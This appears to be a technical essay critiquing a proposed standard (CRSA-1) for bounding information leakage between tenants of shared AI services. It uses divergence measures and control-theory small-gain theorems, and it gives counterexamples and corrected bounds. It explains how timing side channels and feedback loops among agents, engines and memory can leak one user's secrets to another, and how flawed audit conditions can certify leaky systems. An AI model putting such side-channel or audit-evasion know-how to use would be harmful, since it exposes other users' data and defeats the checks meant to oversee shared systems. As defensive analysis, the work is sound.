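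AI-3 limits the change in A's average delay per token. Suppose A's tokens take exactly 50 milliseconds when B is idle, and either 40 or 60 with equal probability when B is busy. The average is 50 in both cases, so the change that AI-3 limits is zero, but A can tell from the delay of a single token whether B is busy. Limiting the change in the average therefore does not limit what A can learn from the full distribution of delays.

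Fields adds a formula for the information that timing can carry, ½ log₂(1 + variance of the signal / variance of the noise) bits per observation. The formula comes from channels whose noise follows a bell curve, and other kinds of noise can let far more information through. If B's activity adds 0 or 1 millisecond and unrelated noise adds 0 or 10, the formula gives 0.007 bits. But the four possible totals (0, 1, 10 and 11) are all different, so A can always tell what B did and receives a full bit.

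Timing can be converted if we know the largest change B can make to any single delay and the distribution of independent noise that the server adds. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a change of μ, Mironov gives a Rényi divergence of αμ²/(2σ²). A change of 10 milliseconds under noise with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds gives 0.01 nats at order 2. Bun and Steinke (2016) note in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* that these divergences add up for independent observations, so 1,000 such requests give 10 nats, and the noise no longer hides much.

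Laplace noise has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, so it can meet a limit at α = ∞, where the divergence of Gaussian noise is infinite. The divergence of Laplace noise there is the change in delay divided by the noise's average size, which is also its scale parameter. Hiding a 200-millisecond difference between a cache hit and a miss to within 0.1 nats would take noise with an average size of two seconds. A server also can't send a token before computing it, so it would need to delay every reply to allow for negative noise.

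If an agent meets AI-4 in every context, the divergence of its tool sequence is zero, with no conversion needed, though AI-4 doesn't limit the arguments of the tool calls. But tests can't cover every context. If 1,000 random tests find no change, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and an attacker doesn't choose contexts at random. Fields reserves the link between AI-4 and his functional for the licensed version.

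AI-5 converts exactly as long as the probability of reading leftover data is zero. If the memory fails to clear once in a million reads, the total variation is at most one in a million, which most engineers would call small. But the functional is infinite at every order from 1 upwards, because the leftover data could never appear without B.

AI-6 is the easiest to convert, because one of its two permitted measures is differential privacy. The conversion still depends on whose data the guarantee protects. Suppose a hospital contributes 1,000 patient records to a shared model, and the guarantee has ε = 0.1 for each record. Because ε grows in proportion to the number of records, it is 100 for the hospital as a whole, which is practically no protection. Fields mentions this scaling for participants with many records but doesn't publish his formula.

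### Why small differences may not add up

Even when every clause is measured in nats, an engineer may not be able to add the results, because KL divergence violates the triangle inequality. Ordinary distances satisfy this inequality, so the direct route between two points is never longer than a route with a stop on the way. But if a pipeline changes a distribution in two steps, each with a small divergence, the divergence between the original and final distributions can exceed the sum of the two.

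If three coins land heads with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the KL divergence is 0.511 nats from the first to the second and 0.144 from the second to the third, or about 0.66 in total. The direct divergence from the first to the third is 1.61.

| Measure (own calculation) | First coin to third, directly | Sum of the two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| KL divergence | 1.61 nats | 0.66 nats |
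| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 3.23 nats | 1.62 nats |
| Rényi divergence, order ∞ | 3.91 nats | 3.91 nats |

The gap arises because the KL divergences for the second step and the direct comparison average over different coins. The third coin differs from the second mainly in how rarely it lands heads. The second step averages over the second coin, which lands heads only 10% of the time, so this difference adds little to the divergence. It adds more to the direct comparison, which averages over the first coin, because that coin lands heads half the time.

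KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, but *CRSA-1* relies on it. Fields writes that drift from a reference distribution "composes additively" along a pipeline "by the triangle inequality on KL divergence", and he bounds the total drift by the sum of the drift at each stage. Suppose the reference is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.01, and two stages move that probability to 0.1 and then to 0.5. His rule gives an upper bound of 0.66 nats, but the true drift is 1.61 nats.

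Mironov proves a weaker inequality for Rényi divergence between distributions that allow the same outcomes. One version is

D_α(P‖Q) ≤ (α − ½)/(α − 1) × D_2α(P‖R) + D_(2α−1)(R‖Q),

where R is the distribution in the middle. To get a limit at order 2, an engineer needs limits at orders 4 and 3 for the two steps, and has to multiply the first by 1.5. For the three coins this gives 3.26 nats, just above the true 3.23. As α approaches 1 the multiplier grows without limit, so this version is useless for KL divergence.

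The bound gets looser as the chain gets longer. Mironov uses the inequality to calculate how privacy weakens when an input changes in several steps. Over eight steps, a limit of ε at order 16 for each step becomes 27ε at order 2, where ordinary addition would give 8ε.

At α = ∞ the ordinary triangle inequality holds. For any outcome, P/Q equals P/R times R/Q, so the largest overall ratio is at most the product of the largest ratios for the two steps, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A mixed version also follows from Mironov's theorem, with the order α for the first term and ∞ for the second:

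D_α(P‖Q) ≤ D_α(P‖R) + D_∞(R‖Q).

This also holds for KL divergence, and would repair the rule in *CRSA-1*. The last stage of the pipeline could keep its KL limit, but every earlier stage would need a limit at α = ∞. For the coins, the repaired rule gives 2.81 nats, which is above 1.61.

Total variation also obeys the triangle inequality, and it stays finite when memory fails to clear once in a million reads. Its weakness is that the same value can describe very different failures. Mironov makes this point about δ, which equals total variation when ε is zero. A leakage of 0.02 could mean that every answer gives A a faint hint about B, or that one answer in fifty reveals B's secret completely.

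## The small-gain theorem in control theory

Because total variation obeys the triangle inequality, an engineer can add up leakage along a chain of components. In a loop, leakage that returns to a component goes out again, so the sum has no last term. Control engineers face the same problem with any device whose output affects its own input. Falb, Freedman and Zames note in *Input-Output Stability* that a two-element loop models many controllers, amplifiers and modulators. The small-gain theorem, which Fields borrows for AI isolation, gives a condition under which the signals in such a loop stay bounded.

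### Two systems in a loop

In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, Zames (1966) looked for stability conditions that engineers could check on the open loop, before connecting its last link. Nyquist's criterion was already such a condition for linear systems that don't change over time, based on how much a loop amplifies and delays signals, and Zames wanted something similar for systems in general. His first theorem is that the closed loop is bounded if the open-loop gain, the factor by which a signal can grow in one trip around the loop, is less than one.

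The proof is short. Let x₁ and x₂ be the sizes of the two systems' outputs, for example the largest value each ever reaches. Suppose each system adds at most a fixed offset ε to whatever it passes on:

x₁ ≤ ε₁ + γ₁₂x₂

x₂ ≤ ε₂ + γ₂₁x₁

Here γ₁₂ is the gain from system 2 to system 1, and γ₂₁ is the gain in the other direction. Substituting the second line into the first gives

x₁ ≤ ε₁ + γ₁₂ε₂ + g x₁, where g = γ₁₂γ₂₁.

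If g is below 1, we can move the last term to the left and divide:

x₁ ≤ (ε₁ + γ₁₂ε₂)/(1 − g).

If g is 1 or more, the inequality puts no limit on x₁. If g is less than 1, the factor 1/(1 − g) is the sum of the geometric series 1 + g + g² + …, where each term is what remains after one more trip round the loop.

In the example of tenants A and B, the bound was 0.04 for an agent with a gain of 1. Suppose the agent also writes the engine's next prompt, and the engine passes on half of the leakage in that prompt. Then g is 0.5, and the agent's bound doubles to 0.08.

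Moving g x₁ to the left side is valid only if x₁ is finite, which is what we want to prove. *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) avoids this circular reasoning by first considering signals only up to some time t. The resulting bound doesn't depend on t, so it holds at all times.

### From one loop to a network

With more components, we can collect the levels in a list x, the local leakages in a list ε and the gains in a matrix Γ, where row i contains the gains into component i. The two inequalities become x ≤ ε + Γx. The largest levels this allows solve x = ε + Γx, and the solution is

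x = (I − Γ)⁻¹ε = ε + Γε + Γ²ε + …,

where I is the identity matrix. The term Γε is leakage that has crossed one connection, Γ²ε has crossed two, and so on. The sum is finite for every ε exactly when the spectral radius of Γ is below 1. Dashkovskiy and colleagues show that a network of stable systems with constant gains is then stable as a whole. For two components, the spectral radius is the square root of γ₁₂γ₂₁, so this is the same condition as before. A chain without loops always has a spectral radius of zero.

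This example uses three components and invented numbers. The engine reads the agent's prompt and a shared memory, the agent reads the engine's answer, and the memory stores what the agent writes.

| Gain into | from the engine | from the agent | from the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If each component adds 0.01 of its own, the totals grow as follows.

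| Connections crossed, at most | Engine | Agent | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| No limit | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.038 |

The spectral radius is about 0.81, so the totals are finite. But the agent's bound is 5.5 times its own leakage, even though no gain in the network exceeds 1.

This network has two loops. The loop between the engine and the agent has a gain of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the loop that also passes through the memory has a gain of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. For a network of this shape, the spectral radius is below 1 exactly when the two loop gains add up to less than 1.

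If both gains into the engine rise to 0.9 and the gain into the memory rises to 0.8, the loop gains become 0.72 and 0.576. Leakage still shrinks on every trip round either loop, but the loop gains add up to about 1.3 and the spectral radius is about 1.11, so there is no finite bound. The small-gain condition is usually summarized as requiring leakage to shrink each time it goes round a loop, but this requirement is too weak when loops share a component and their contributions add.

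The summary is correct if each component passes on only the strongest thing it receives:

x₁ ≤ max(ε₁, γ₁₂x₂, γ₁₃x₃), and likewise for the others.

This version assumes that leakage from different sources does not add up. If every loop has a gain below 1, a route that includes a loop always delivers less than the same route without it. The bound is then the largest value obtained by multiplying a local leakage by the gains along a route that visits no component twice. The second network passes this test, and its bound is 0.01 for every component. Control engineers call this result the cyclic-small-gain theorem. *Robust Control of Nonlinear Strict-feedback Systems with Measurement Errors*, by Liu, Jiang and Hill, uses it to design controllers that tolerate faulty sensor readings. Applying it to leakage is harder to justify, because what A learns from the agent's prompt and from the memory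 can add up.

An auditor can check the condition for the additive version without computing eigenvalues. Dashkovskiy and colleagues show that if the spectral radius is below 1, it is possible to give each component a positive weight so that the weighted gains into it add up to less than its own weight. The reverse is also true, so a list of weights is enough to prove that a network passes. For the first network, the weights 1, 0.9 and 0.6 for engine, agent and memory work:

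- engine: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, below 1
- agent: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, below 0.9
- memory: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, below 0.6

### When the gain depends on the size of the signal

Many systems don't have a constant gain. If a component turns a disturbance of size s into one of size 4s², an engineer who tests it with disturbances of 0.1 finds a gain of 0.4, but at 0.3 the gain is 1.2. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, therefore replace each gain with a function γ(s). Their condition is that a signal comes back no larger than it started, even after each system's output has been enlarged by a safety margin. With margins of 10%, for example,

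1.1 × γ₂(1.1 × γ₁(s)) ≤ s.

The small-gain condition may hold only for signals above some size, in which case the signals stay bounded but may not die out. If it holds only for signals below some size, the guarantee is local. Testing only small disturbances gives evidence for a local guarantee at most.

For networks, Dashkovskiy and colleagues require that, for any set of levels other than all zeros, at least one component receives too little from the others to stay at its level, again with a margin.

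The margin is necessary, and they give an example that fails without it. Two identical systems feed each other, each with the gain function γ(s) = s(1 − e^(−s)), and both receive the same outside input u. Since γ(s) is less than s for every s > 0, every signal shrinks on its way round the loop, but larger signals shrink by a smaller fraction. An input of u = se^(−s) is enough to hold both systems at level s. Holding them at 10 takes an input of about 0.00045, and holding them at 20 takes only about 0.00000004, so a bound on the input gives no useful bound on the levels. Constant gains avoid this problem, because a loop gain of 0.99 removes 1% of a signal of any size.

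### A finite bound can be a large one

The theorem guarantees only that the levels are finite, and they can still be large. For a single loop, the factor 1/(1 − g) grows without limit as g approaches 1.

| Loop gain g | Factor 1/(1 − g) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

When the gain is near 1, a small error in measuring it changes the factor a lot. If an engineer measures a gain of 0.95, give or take 0.04, the factor could be anywhere between 11 and 100.

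The spectral radius alone is an even poorer guide. Two connections in a row with a gain of 10 each multiply leakage by 100, yet the chain satisfies the small-gain condition because its spectral radius is zero. Showing that leakage is finite is useless when it is measured in total variation, which can never exceed 1. A provider who has promised A and B a limit of 0.03 has to compute (I − Γ)⁻¹ε and compare the result with 0.03.

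A cruder test does give a bound directly. If the gains into each component add up to at most r, where r is below 1, no level exceeds the largest local leakage divided by 1 − r. The test uses the largest row sum of Γ, one of the matrix norms that Caravelli (2025) defines in *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*. The first network has a spectral radius of only 0.81 but just fails this test, because the gains into the engine add up to exactly 1.

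### What the measure has to satisfy

The derivation relies on unstated assumptions about how we measure size. The first inequality, x₁ ≤ ε₁ + γ₁₂x₂, holds only if the size of two changes together is at most the sum of their sizes. KL divergence lacks this property, as we saw in the three-coin example, so the inequality can be false even when the second component relays its input unchanged.

Components can use different measures. A gain can convert one unit into another, such as milliseconds of delay into nats, as long as the conversion is a valid upper bound. The units cancel around a loop, so changing them doesn't affect the spectral radius. The theorem is therefore a little less restrictive than plain addition, though Fields's clauses would still need those conversions.

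The inequalities must also hold for everything A observes, taken together. If an auditor enters the two zeros from the exclusive-or example into ε, the theorem returns zero for a system that reveals the secret, because the arithmetic, though correct, starts from a false inequality.

### Why stable systems fail the test

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and many stable loops fail it. Suppose one component moves gradually towards its input, and the other triples the result, reverses its sign and feeds it back. With an outside disturbance d, the first component's value x changes at the rate

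−x − 3x + d = −4x + d,

so it settles at d/4. The feedback makes the disturbance smaller, and the loop is stable. But the gains are 1 and 3, and their product is 3. A gain records how large a signal is and not its direction, so the theorem has to allow for the case where everything that returns pushes the same way. Gains are also worst cases, and the input that is worst for one component may be one that the other never produces.

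*Compositional Small-Gain and Small-Phase Stability Analysis* (Ponomarev, 2026) reduces this pessimism for linear systems that don't change over time. Such a system responds to a sine wave with another sine wave of the same frequency, scaled by the gain and shifted by the phase. A loop with reversed feedback can sustain a wave only if one trip round the loop shifts it by half a cycle, or 180 degrees. The loop is therefore stable if, at each frequency, either the gains multiply to less than 1 or the total phase stays away from 180 degrees. The loop two paragraphs above passes easily, because its first component shifts a wave by less than 90 degrees and the tripling adds no shift.

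This gain-or-phase test for two systems already existed, and Ponomarev extends it to larger networks. Gains are easy to combine. They multiply in series and add in parallel, and a feedback loop of two systems with gains γ₁ and γ₂ has a gain of at most 1/(1/γ₁ − γ₂), so gains of 2 and 0.3 give a loop with a gain of up to 5. Phases are harder to combine when a system has several channels, because the phase range of a chain can be wider than the sum of its parts' ranges. Ponomarev handles this by tracking several more quantities, including the Crawford number, which measures how far a system's response stays from zero. In one example with a single loop, this method proves stability for a larger range of systems than applying the gain and phase tests directly, because the gain is high.

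The method works best when all of a system's channels behave nearly alike, and it is still conservative. It also requires the system to be linear. A language model is not linear and its text has no phase, so a less pessimistic bound on leakage will have to rely on some other structure.

### From verified parts to a verified whole

Control engineers use these theorems for much the same purpose that Fields has in mind, to check parts separately and draw conclusions about the whole. They often use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls whenever it is large compared with the outside disturbance. If a system has one, it is stable. *Small gain theorems for large scale systems and construction of ISS Lyapunov functions* (2009) builds such a function for a whole network by dividing each part's function by a weight like the ones above and taking the largest result. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer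 and Wirth, in *Applications of the general Lyapunov ISS small-gain theorem for networks*, apply the method to formation control, a neuronal network and electronic circuits. Nešić and Liberzon, in *A small-gain approach to stability analysis of hybrid systems*, apply small-gain theorems to hybrid systems, which combine gradual change with sudden jumps.

Abbas and Fainekos (2015), in *Towards composition of conformant systems*, come closer to certification. Engineers often verify a simple model of a controller and then replace it with more detailed versions. A replacement conforms to the original if its outputs stay within ε of the original's in value and within τ in timing. Abbas and Fainekos ask whether engineers can swap a conforming part into a verified loop of controller and plant and know, without reanalyzing the loop, that it still conforms.

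Abbas and Fainekos prove that when the components of a loop are replaced, the new loop has a tolerance that is a function of the tolerances of its parts, for example the larger of the two. The theorem requires a condition that they call small-gain, although it looks quite different from a product of gains. Connecting two components restricts what each can do, because each must respond to the other. The condition limits how much the connection may restrict the replacements compared with the originals. Abbas and Fainekos acknowledge that the conditions are hard to check, and their simpler version is more conservative.

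The proof also seems to have a gap, because it picks the best response for each replacement separately and assumes that both can happen at once. Suppose the original controller and plant both output 1 at time 1. The new controller outputs 1 if it acts at time 1 and 0 if it acts at time 2, while the new plant does the opposite. With a timing tolerance of one unit, each replacement can match its original exactly. Once connected, they have to act at the same time, so one of them always outputs 0. The loop's error in value is 1, but the theorem puts it at 0. ("Non-increasing" in the theorem is taken here as a misprint for "non-decreasing", since no non-increasing function can meet the condition.) A theorem of this kind needs a further assumption that the good responses are compatible, much like the one in McLean's theorem for loops.

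Researchers have also begun to put language models into control loops. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey designs in which the model acts as a slow supervisor that adjusts the goals of a fast, conventional controller. They treat the model's mistakes as an outside disturbance. If the fast loop is stable and the mistakes are bounded, the behaviour of the whole system should be bounded too. They call this "a design template, not a theorem" and find that formal stability proofs are widely lacking.

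Their bound on the mistakes also holds only with some probability, and they allow large mistakes to be fairly common. Suppose a model stays within its error limit in 99.9% of calls. If the calls are independent, the chance that it exceeds the limit at least once in 1,000 calls is 63%. A small-gain bound that assumes the model stays within the limit does not cover that case.

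## The small-gain condition proposed for AI isolation

Fields's main theorem applies the small-gain condition to AI services. Its public statement is a few lines long and can be tested on the linear model from control theory, in which each component adds its own leakage to a multiple of whatever reaches it. The tests below use invented numbers, and the counterexamples are not from Fields.

### The theorem as published

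Fields divides a system into n components and gives each a contamination gain, the largest possible ratio of output to input contamination:

γᵢ = sup (C_out / C_in), over all C_in > 0.

His theorem states that if every component meets its clauses and

γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γₙ < 1,

then the contamination of the whole system is at most

max ε / (1 − γ₁γ₂…γₙ),

where max ε is the largest of the limits that the clauses set for the components. A component can therefore have a gain above 1 if others make up for it. If the product is 1 or more, Fields expects "contamination resonance", in which feedback amplifies a small initial leak without limit. He adapts the result from H∞ control, the branch of control theory that designs for worst-case disturbances.

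The bound requires a single ε for each component, but a component can fall under several clauses, each with its own measure. The tests below assume that these measures have already been converted to one scale.

### A component that leaks by itself

If an agent passes on half of the leakage that reaches it and adds 0.02 of its own, Fields's ratio depends on how much leakage arrives.

| Leakage that arrives | Leakage that leaves | Ratio |
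|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.0205 | 20.5 |

The ratio grows without limit as the input shrinks, so the agent's gain is infinite. The same is true of any component that adds leakage of its own, however little. Taken literally, the theorem covers only components that add none, and these don't need a limit ε.

Control theorists avoid the problem by separating the two effects. In the network theorem of Dashkovskiy and colleagues, each subsystem has a gain for each other subsystem's effect on it and a separate term for outside disturbances. Fields probably intends a similar separation, because his lemmas for chains and layers list local leakage separately from the gains. The gains in the remaining tests therefore include only the leakage a component passes on, so this agent's gain is 0.5.

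### One product for every layout

The product of the gains does not depend on how the components are connected. For example, three components with gains of 2, 1 and 0.1 always have a product of 0.2. But if the first two feed each other and the third only receives, leakage doubles on every trip round the loop and has no finite bound. The third component lowers the product but does not reduce leakage in the loop.

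A provider could exploit this by attaching a log that keeps 1% of the leakage it receives. The log multiplies the product by 0.01, so any system with a product below 100 would pass, even though none of its loops had changed.

The condition also rejects systems whose leakage is finite. In a chain of three components that each have a gain of 2 and add 0.01, the outputs leak 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07. The product of the gains is 8, which according to Fields means resonance, but the chain has no feedback and its leakage stops at 0.07.

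The product of the gains can be misleading even when every component weakens what it receives. In the second network of engine, agent and memory from the section on control theory, the engine has a gain of 0.9, and the agent and memory each have a gain of 0.8. The product is 0.576, so the network meets the condition, but it has no finite bound because its two loops overlap.

The product condition is right for a single ring, where each component feeds only the next and the last feeds the first. Fields seems to have this layout in mind when he describes contamination going around "the full system loop". But an agent that calls several tools and writes to a memory already has more than one loop.

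### A bound that is too low

The printed bound is wrong even for a ring. If two components feed each other, each with a gain of 0.5 and a local leakage of 0.02, then by symmetry both settle at the same level x. Since x = 0.02 + 0.5x, x is 0.04. Fields's formula gives 0.02/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.027. A provider who has promised tenants A and B a limit of 0.03 and relies on this formula would approve a system that can leak 0.04.

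The formula leaves out part of the other component's contribution. For the first of two components, the correct numerator is ε₁ + γ₁₂ε₂, but Fields uses only the larger of ε₁ and ε₂. The gap between his bound and the actual leakage can be much wider when the gains are unequal. With gains of 10 and 0.05 and a local leakage of 0.01 in each component, his bound is 0.02, but leakage in the component with gain 10 reaches 0.22.

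Fields's bound gets smaller as the ring gets longer, even when the level stays the same. If every component has a gain of 0.9 and the same local leakage ε, the level is 10ε for a ring of any length, but the bound is 5.3ε for two components, 1.5ε for ten and barely more than ε for fifty.

Real systems may leak less than the linear model's upper limit, but a simple case without a loop reaches it exactly. Suppose the engine leaks 0.02 nats about B, the search tool independently leaks another 0.02, and the agent relays everything. Rényi divergences of independent observations add up, so A receives 0.04 nats. The agent's gain is 1. The engine receives no leakage from elsewhere, so its gain counts as 0, and the theorem gives an upper limit of only 0.02 nats. Fields's own rule for independent leaks, stated earlier in the same document, adds them and gives the correct 0.04.

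The printed bound holds in some special cases. If only one component in a ring leaks, the leakage at that component's output is exactly ε divided by 1 minus the product of the gains. The bound also holds if components pass on only the strongest leak they receive, provided no gain exceeds 1 and every loop has a gain below 1.

### What the withheld proof could settle

According to Fields, the private version contains a model of the feedback connections, a formulation in "the Rényi metric", a geometric series and a derivation of the final bound. These details could clarify what he means by a gain, whether the components must form a ring and which output the system bound refers to. The private version might also contain extra premises that make a narrower theorem true.

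The private version cannot prove the statement as printed, because that statement has a counterexample. If the private version has extra premises, anyone who relies on the public one could apply the theorem where it fails. The geometric series also needs a measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and Rényi divergence generally does not.

Fields lists a machine-checked proof, in a program such as Coq or Isabelle, as future work. That would be a good test, since these programs accept a proof only if every premise is explicit. He already asks auditors to verify "Small Gain condition satisfied" before they accept a claim of compliance. For most layouts this is the wrong condition to check, even if the auditor uses the licensed value for every gain.

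### A corrected statement

The network model from control theory supplies a replacement. Suppose all levels are finite and satisfy x ≤ ε + Γx, where x lists the total leakage in each component's output, ε the limits on what each adds, and Γ the gains between them. If the spectral radius of Γ is below 1, then

x ≤ (I − Γ)⁻¹ε

for every component. In the table, all components in a system add the same local leakage ε, and the bounds are for the component with the highest level.

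| System (own calculation) | Product of gains | Fields's bound | Spectral radius | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with gains 2 and 1, plus a receiver with gain 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.25ε | 1.41 | None |
| Chain of three with gain 2 | 8 | None | 0 | 7ε |
| Engine, agent and memory | 0.576 | 2.4ε | 1.11 | None |
| Loop with gains 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.3ε | 0.5 | 2ε |
| Loop with gains 10 and 0.05 | 0.5 | 2ε | 0.71 | 22ε |

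*Nonlinear small-gain theorems for input-to-state stability of infinite interconnections* (Mironchenko, Kawan and Glück, 2020) gives the same spectral-radius condition for networks with constant gains and infinitely many parts. This could matter for agents that start other agents, because such a system has no fixed number of parts.

A provider still has to work out which levels A can observe. If A sees both the agent's answers and the engine's response times, A can receive up to the sum of the two levels. In the first network of engine, agent and memory, where each component adds 0.01, the highest single level is 0.056, but A could receive up to 0.111.

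### What the corrected statement still assumes

Most of the remaining difficulty is in establishing the inequality for each component. This requires a measure under which the combined leak is at most the sum of the separate leaks. The inequality must also cover every channel, including hidden state that components share, and hold when B chooses inputs based on what B has seen. The local limits and gains must hold in the connected system as well as when each component is tested separately.

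Control theory also has a different aim, which is usually to keep a signal from ever getting too large, so a limit on its peak is enough. But A can save every answer and study them together. Total contamination can therefore keep growing even if its level at each moment never rises, as happens with repeated timing measurements. Fields's "temporal invariant" has the same gap, because it only requires contamination to stay within the limit at every time step. To cover a whole session, x and ε would have to refer to everything A sees during it, and ε would then usually grow with the session's length.

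The condition also assumes that each component, left alone, gradually forgets. Dashkovskiy and colleagues define a stable subsystem as one where, among other things, the effect of the starting state dies away. An agent's memory may not behave like this. Suppose a memory keeps 90% of its leakage from one round to the next and takes in 20% of the agent's. A one-round test gives a gain of 0.2, but if the agent's leakage stays constant, the memory's leakage builds up to 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 times the agent's. If the agent then passes on 80% of what the memory holds, the loop gain is 1.6, rather than the 0.16 that the one-round test would imply, and the leakage grows by 6% per round.

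*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) measured gains between three language-model agents that judged each other's answers. All three were built on DeepSeek-chat but had different instructions about which reasoning style to prefer. The gain was how far 20 rounds of judging by one agent shifted another's mix of reasoning strategies, and it ranged from 0.157 to 0.352. Influence faded when the agents formed a chain. When all three were connected to each other, their strategies became slightly less diverse, which fits the point that the layout of connections matters.

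Liu calls the fully connected case a cascade because its matrix has a spectral radius of 1.402. But Liu sets each agent's gain on itself to 1, so any positive influence around a loop pushes the radius above 1. Without those entries, the radius would be 0.402 and influence would die out. The entries of 1 represent agents that never lose what they have absorbed, so whether the case counts as a cascade depends on how long an agent's state persists. Liu acknowledges the effect of this choice and leaves the more conventional matrix for later work. The experiment is small, with four runs for the chain, and measures shifts in preference rather than leakage between tenants. Its gains can't be used in an isolation audit, but an engineer might use a similar method to estimate a gain matrix one connection at a time.

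### The version for several models

In *CRSA-1*, Fields replaces the product with a gain matrix. Each intended connection from one model to another contributes the receiving model's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the model can magnify a difference between two inputs. Models that share hardware get an additional gain for the infrastructure. Fields states that every principal's influence on another stays bounded over repeated runs "if and only if" the matrix's spectral radius is below 1.

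The new condition repairs the fault with layouts. It correctly rejects the loop with gains 2 and 1 and the network of engine, agent and memory, and attaching a log to the side no longer changes the result. Two 2026 papers on agents use similar mathematics. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* models the spread of false claims as a linear process governed by a spectral radius. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* uses the inverse matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ to trace how a disturbance spreads between agents. Because it fixes γ at 0.9 and scales each agent's connection weights to add up to 1, its spectral radius can distinguish layouts with loops from those without, but not strong loops from weak ones.

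Fields's theorem still omits local leakage. His proof sketch starts with an initial leakage c₀ and multiplies it by Γ after each run, leaving Γⁿc₀ after n runs. For the loop with two gains of 0.5, this falls towards zero, so Fields would call the contamination transient. But if each component adds 0.02 on every run, the level settles at 0.04. The treatment of shared hardware has the same fault. A GPU can expose B's data even if no leakage has reached either model before, but a gain can only multiply existing leakage, so the result here would be zero. The new theorem drops the first theorem's incorrect bound but gives no figure to replace it.

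The "only if" half of the theorem is also false. If two models that each have a gain of 1 pass an initial leak back and forth, the leak never grows, though the spectral radius is exactly 1. A radius above 1 doesn't prove that leaks will grow in a real system either, since the matrix entries are worst-case values.

Fields's corollary on pipelines contradicts the theorem it is supposed to follow from. He says that for k models in a row with the same Lipschitz constant L, the condition becomes Lᵏ < 1, and he derives a maximum depth of just under 100 models for L = 0.99 and just under 20 for L = 0.95. But a pipeline has no loops, so the spectral radius of his matrix is zero at any depth. Lᵏ is also below 1 at every depth if L is. His limit, k < −1/log L, requires Lᵏ to be greater than 1/e, or about 0.37. For L = 0.99, it allows a pipeline of 50 models, which passes on 61% of the leakage it receives,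 but forbids one of 200, which passes on 13%.

Fields makes the spectral-radius condition mandatory at C2, the second-highest of his four conformance levels, and above. At C2, operators must also declare limits on leakage through shared hardware for each pair of principals. These limits would provide some of the numbers that the corrected formula needs, but *CRSA-1* doesn't require operators to combine them with the matrix. Fields acknowledges that the matrix includes only channels that someone has identified and measured.

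The Lipschitz constants are a more basic problem, because they are defined by numerical distance, while Fields measures contamination by total variation or KL divergence. Suppose a model divides its input by ten, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of 0.1. If B's secret bit makes the input 0 or 1, A receives 0 or 0.1, and the two can still always be told apart. The total variation is 1 before and after, so the gain in that measure is 1 rather than 0.1. With ten such models in a row, the numerical difference falls to one ten-billionth, but the secret can still be recovered from the output if it has enough digits.

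## Whether a component can amplify leakage

The corrected small-gain formula doesn't determine how large the gains can be. Fields thinks some components have a gain above 1, and that a system can tolerate them if other components weaken the leakage enough. But as in the example of tenants A and B, a gain measured in total variation can't exceed 1 unless the component has another source of information about B. The same is true of gains measured in the Rényi divergences that Fields's formula uses.

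### Processing adds no information

The reason is the data-processing inequality. Suppose a component receives a message Y and produces an output Z, possibly with some random choices of its own. Let P and Q be the distributions of Y for two of B's possible secrets, and P′ and Q′ the resulting distributions of Z. If the component has no other access to the secret, then

D(P′‖Q′) ≤ D(P‖Q).

This holds for total variation, KL divergence and Rényi divergence of every positive order. If X is the secret, the mutual information version is I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

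The proof is easiest at α = ∞. Suppose no message is more than twice as likely under P as under Q. The component turns each message into a particular output z with a probability that doesn't depend on the secret. P′(z) and Q′(z) are therefore weighted sums of the message probabilities under P and Q, with the same weights, so P′(z) is at most twice Q′(z).

A component that multiplies every number by ten makes numerical differences ten times larger but reveals nothing new. Similarly, turning up the volume on a noisy recording makes both the voice and the noise louder, so the words are no easier to tell apart.

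Fields lists the data-processing inequality among the properties of Rényi divergence, but this inequality limits his gain to at most 1 for any component that only processes what it receives. The product of such gains therefore can't exceed 1. If the product is exactly 1, an initial leak can circulate forever, but it can't grow, although Fields says it does in "contamination resonance".

Leakage can still build up in a loop if components read B's data again on each trip. Suppose each reading changes the probability of anything in the component's output by at most 0.01, whatever has happened before. Then 20 readings change the probability of anything A sees by at most 0.2, because the steps in between add nothing. This bound doesn't depend on the gains, so it also applies to the second network of engine, agent and memory, for which the small-gain formula gave no finite bound. If each of those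 three components reads B's data once and adds 0.01, the total is at most 0.03. The small-gain formula counts every route as if it carried new information, even when several routes carry copies of the same leak.

The inequality assumes an observer with unlimited skill and patience. An agent that condenses 10,000 lines of logs into one sentence about B can make a leak much easier to notice, even though the information was already in the logs. A provider that cares about what a casual reader would notice needs a different measure, for which the inequality may not hold.

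### How much a noisy step removes

Many components destroy some of the information they receive. A component's contraction coefficient is the largest ratio of outgoing to incoming divergence over all pairs of different input distributions. It equals Fields's gain for a component that adds no leakage of its own.

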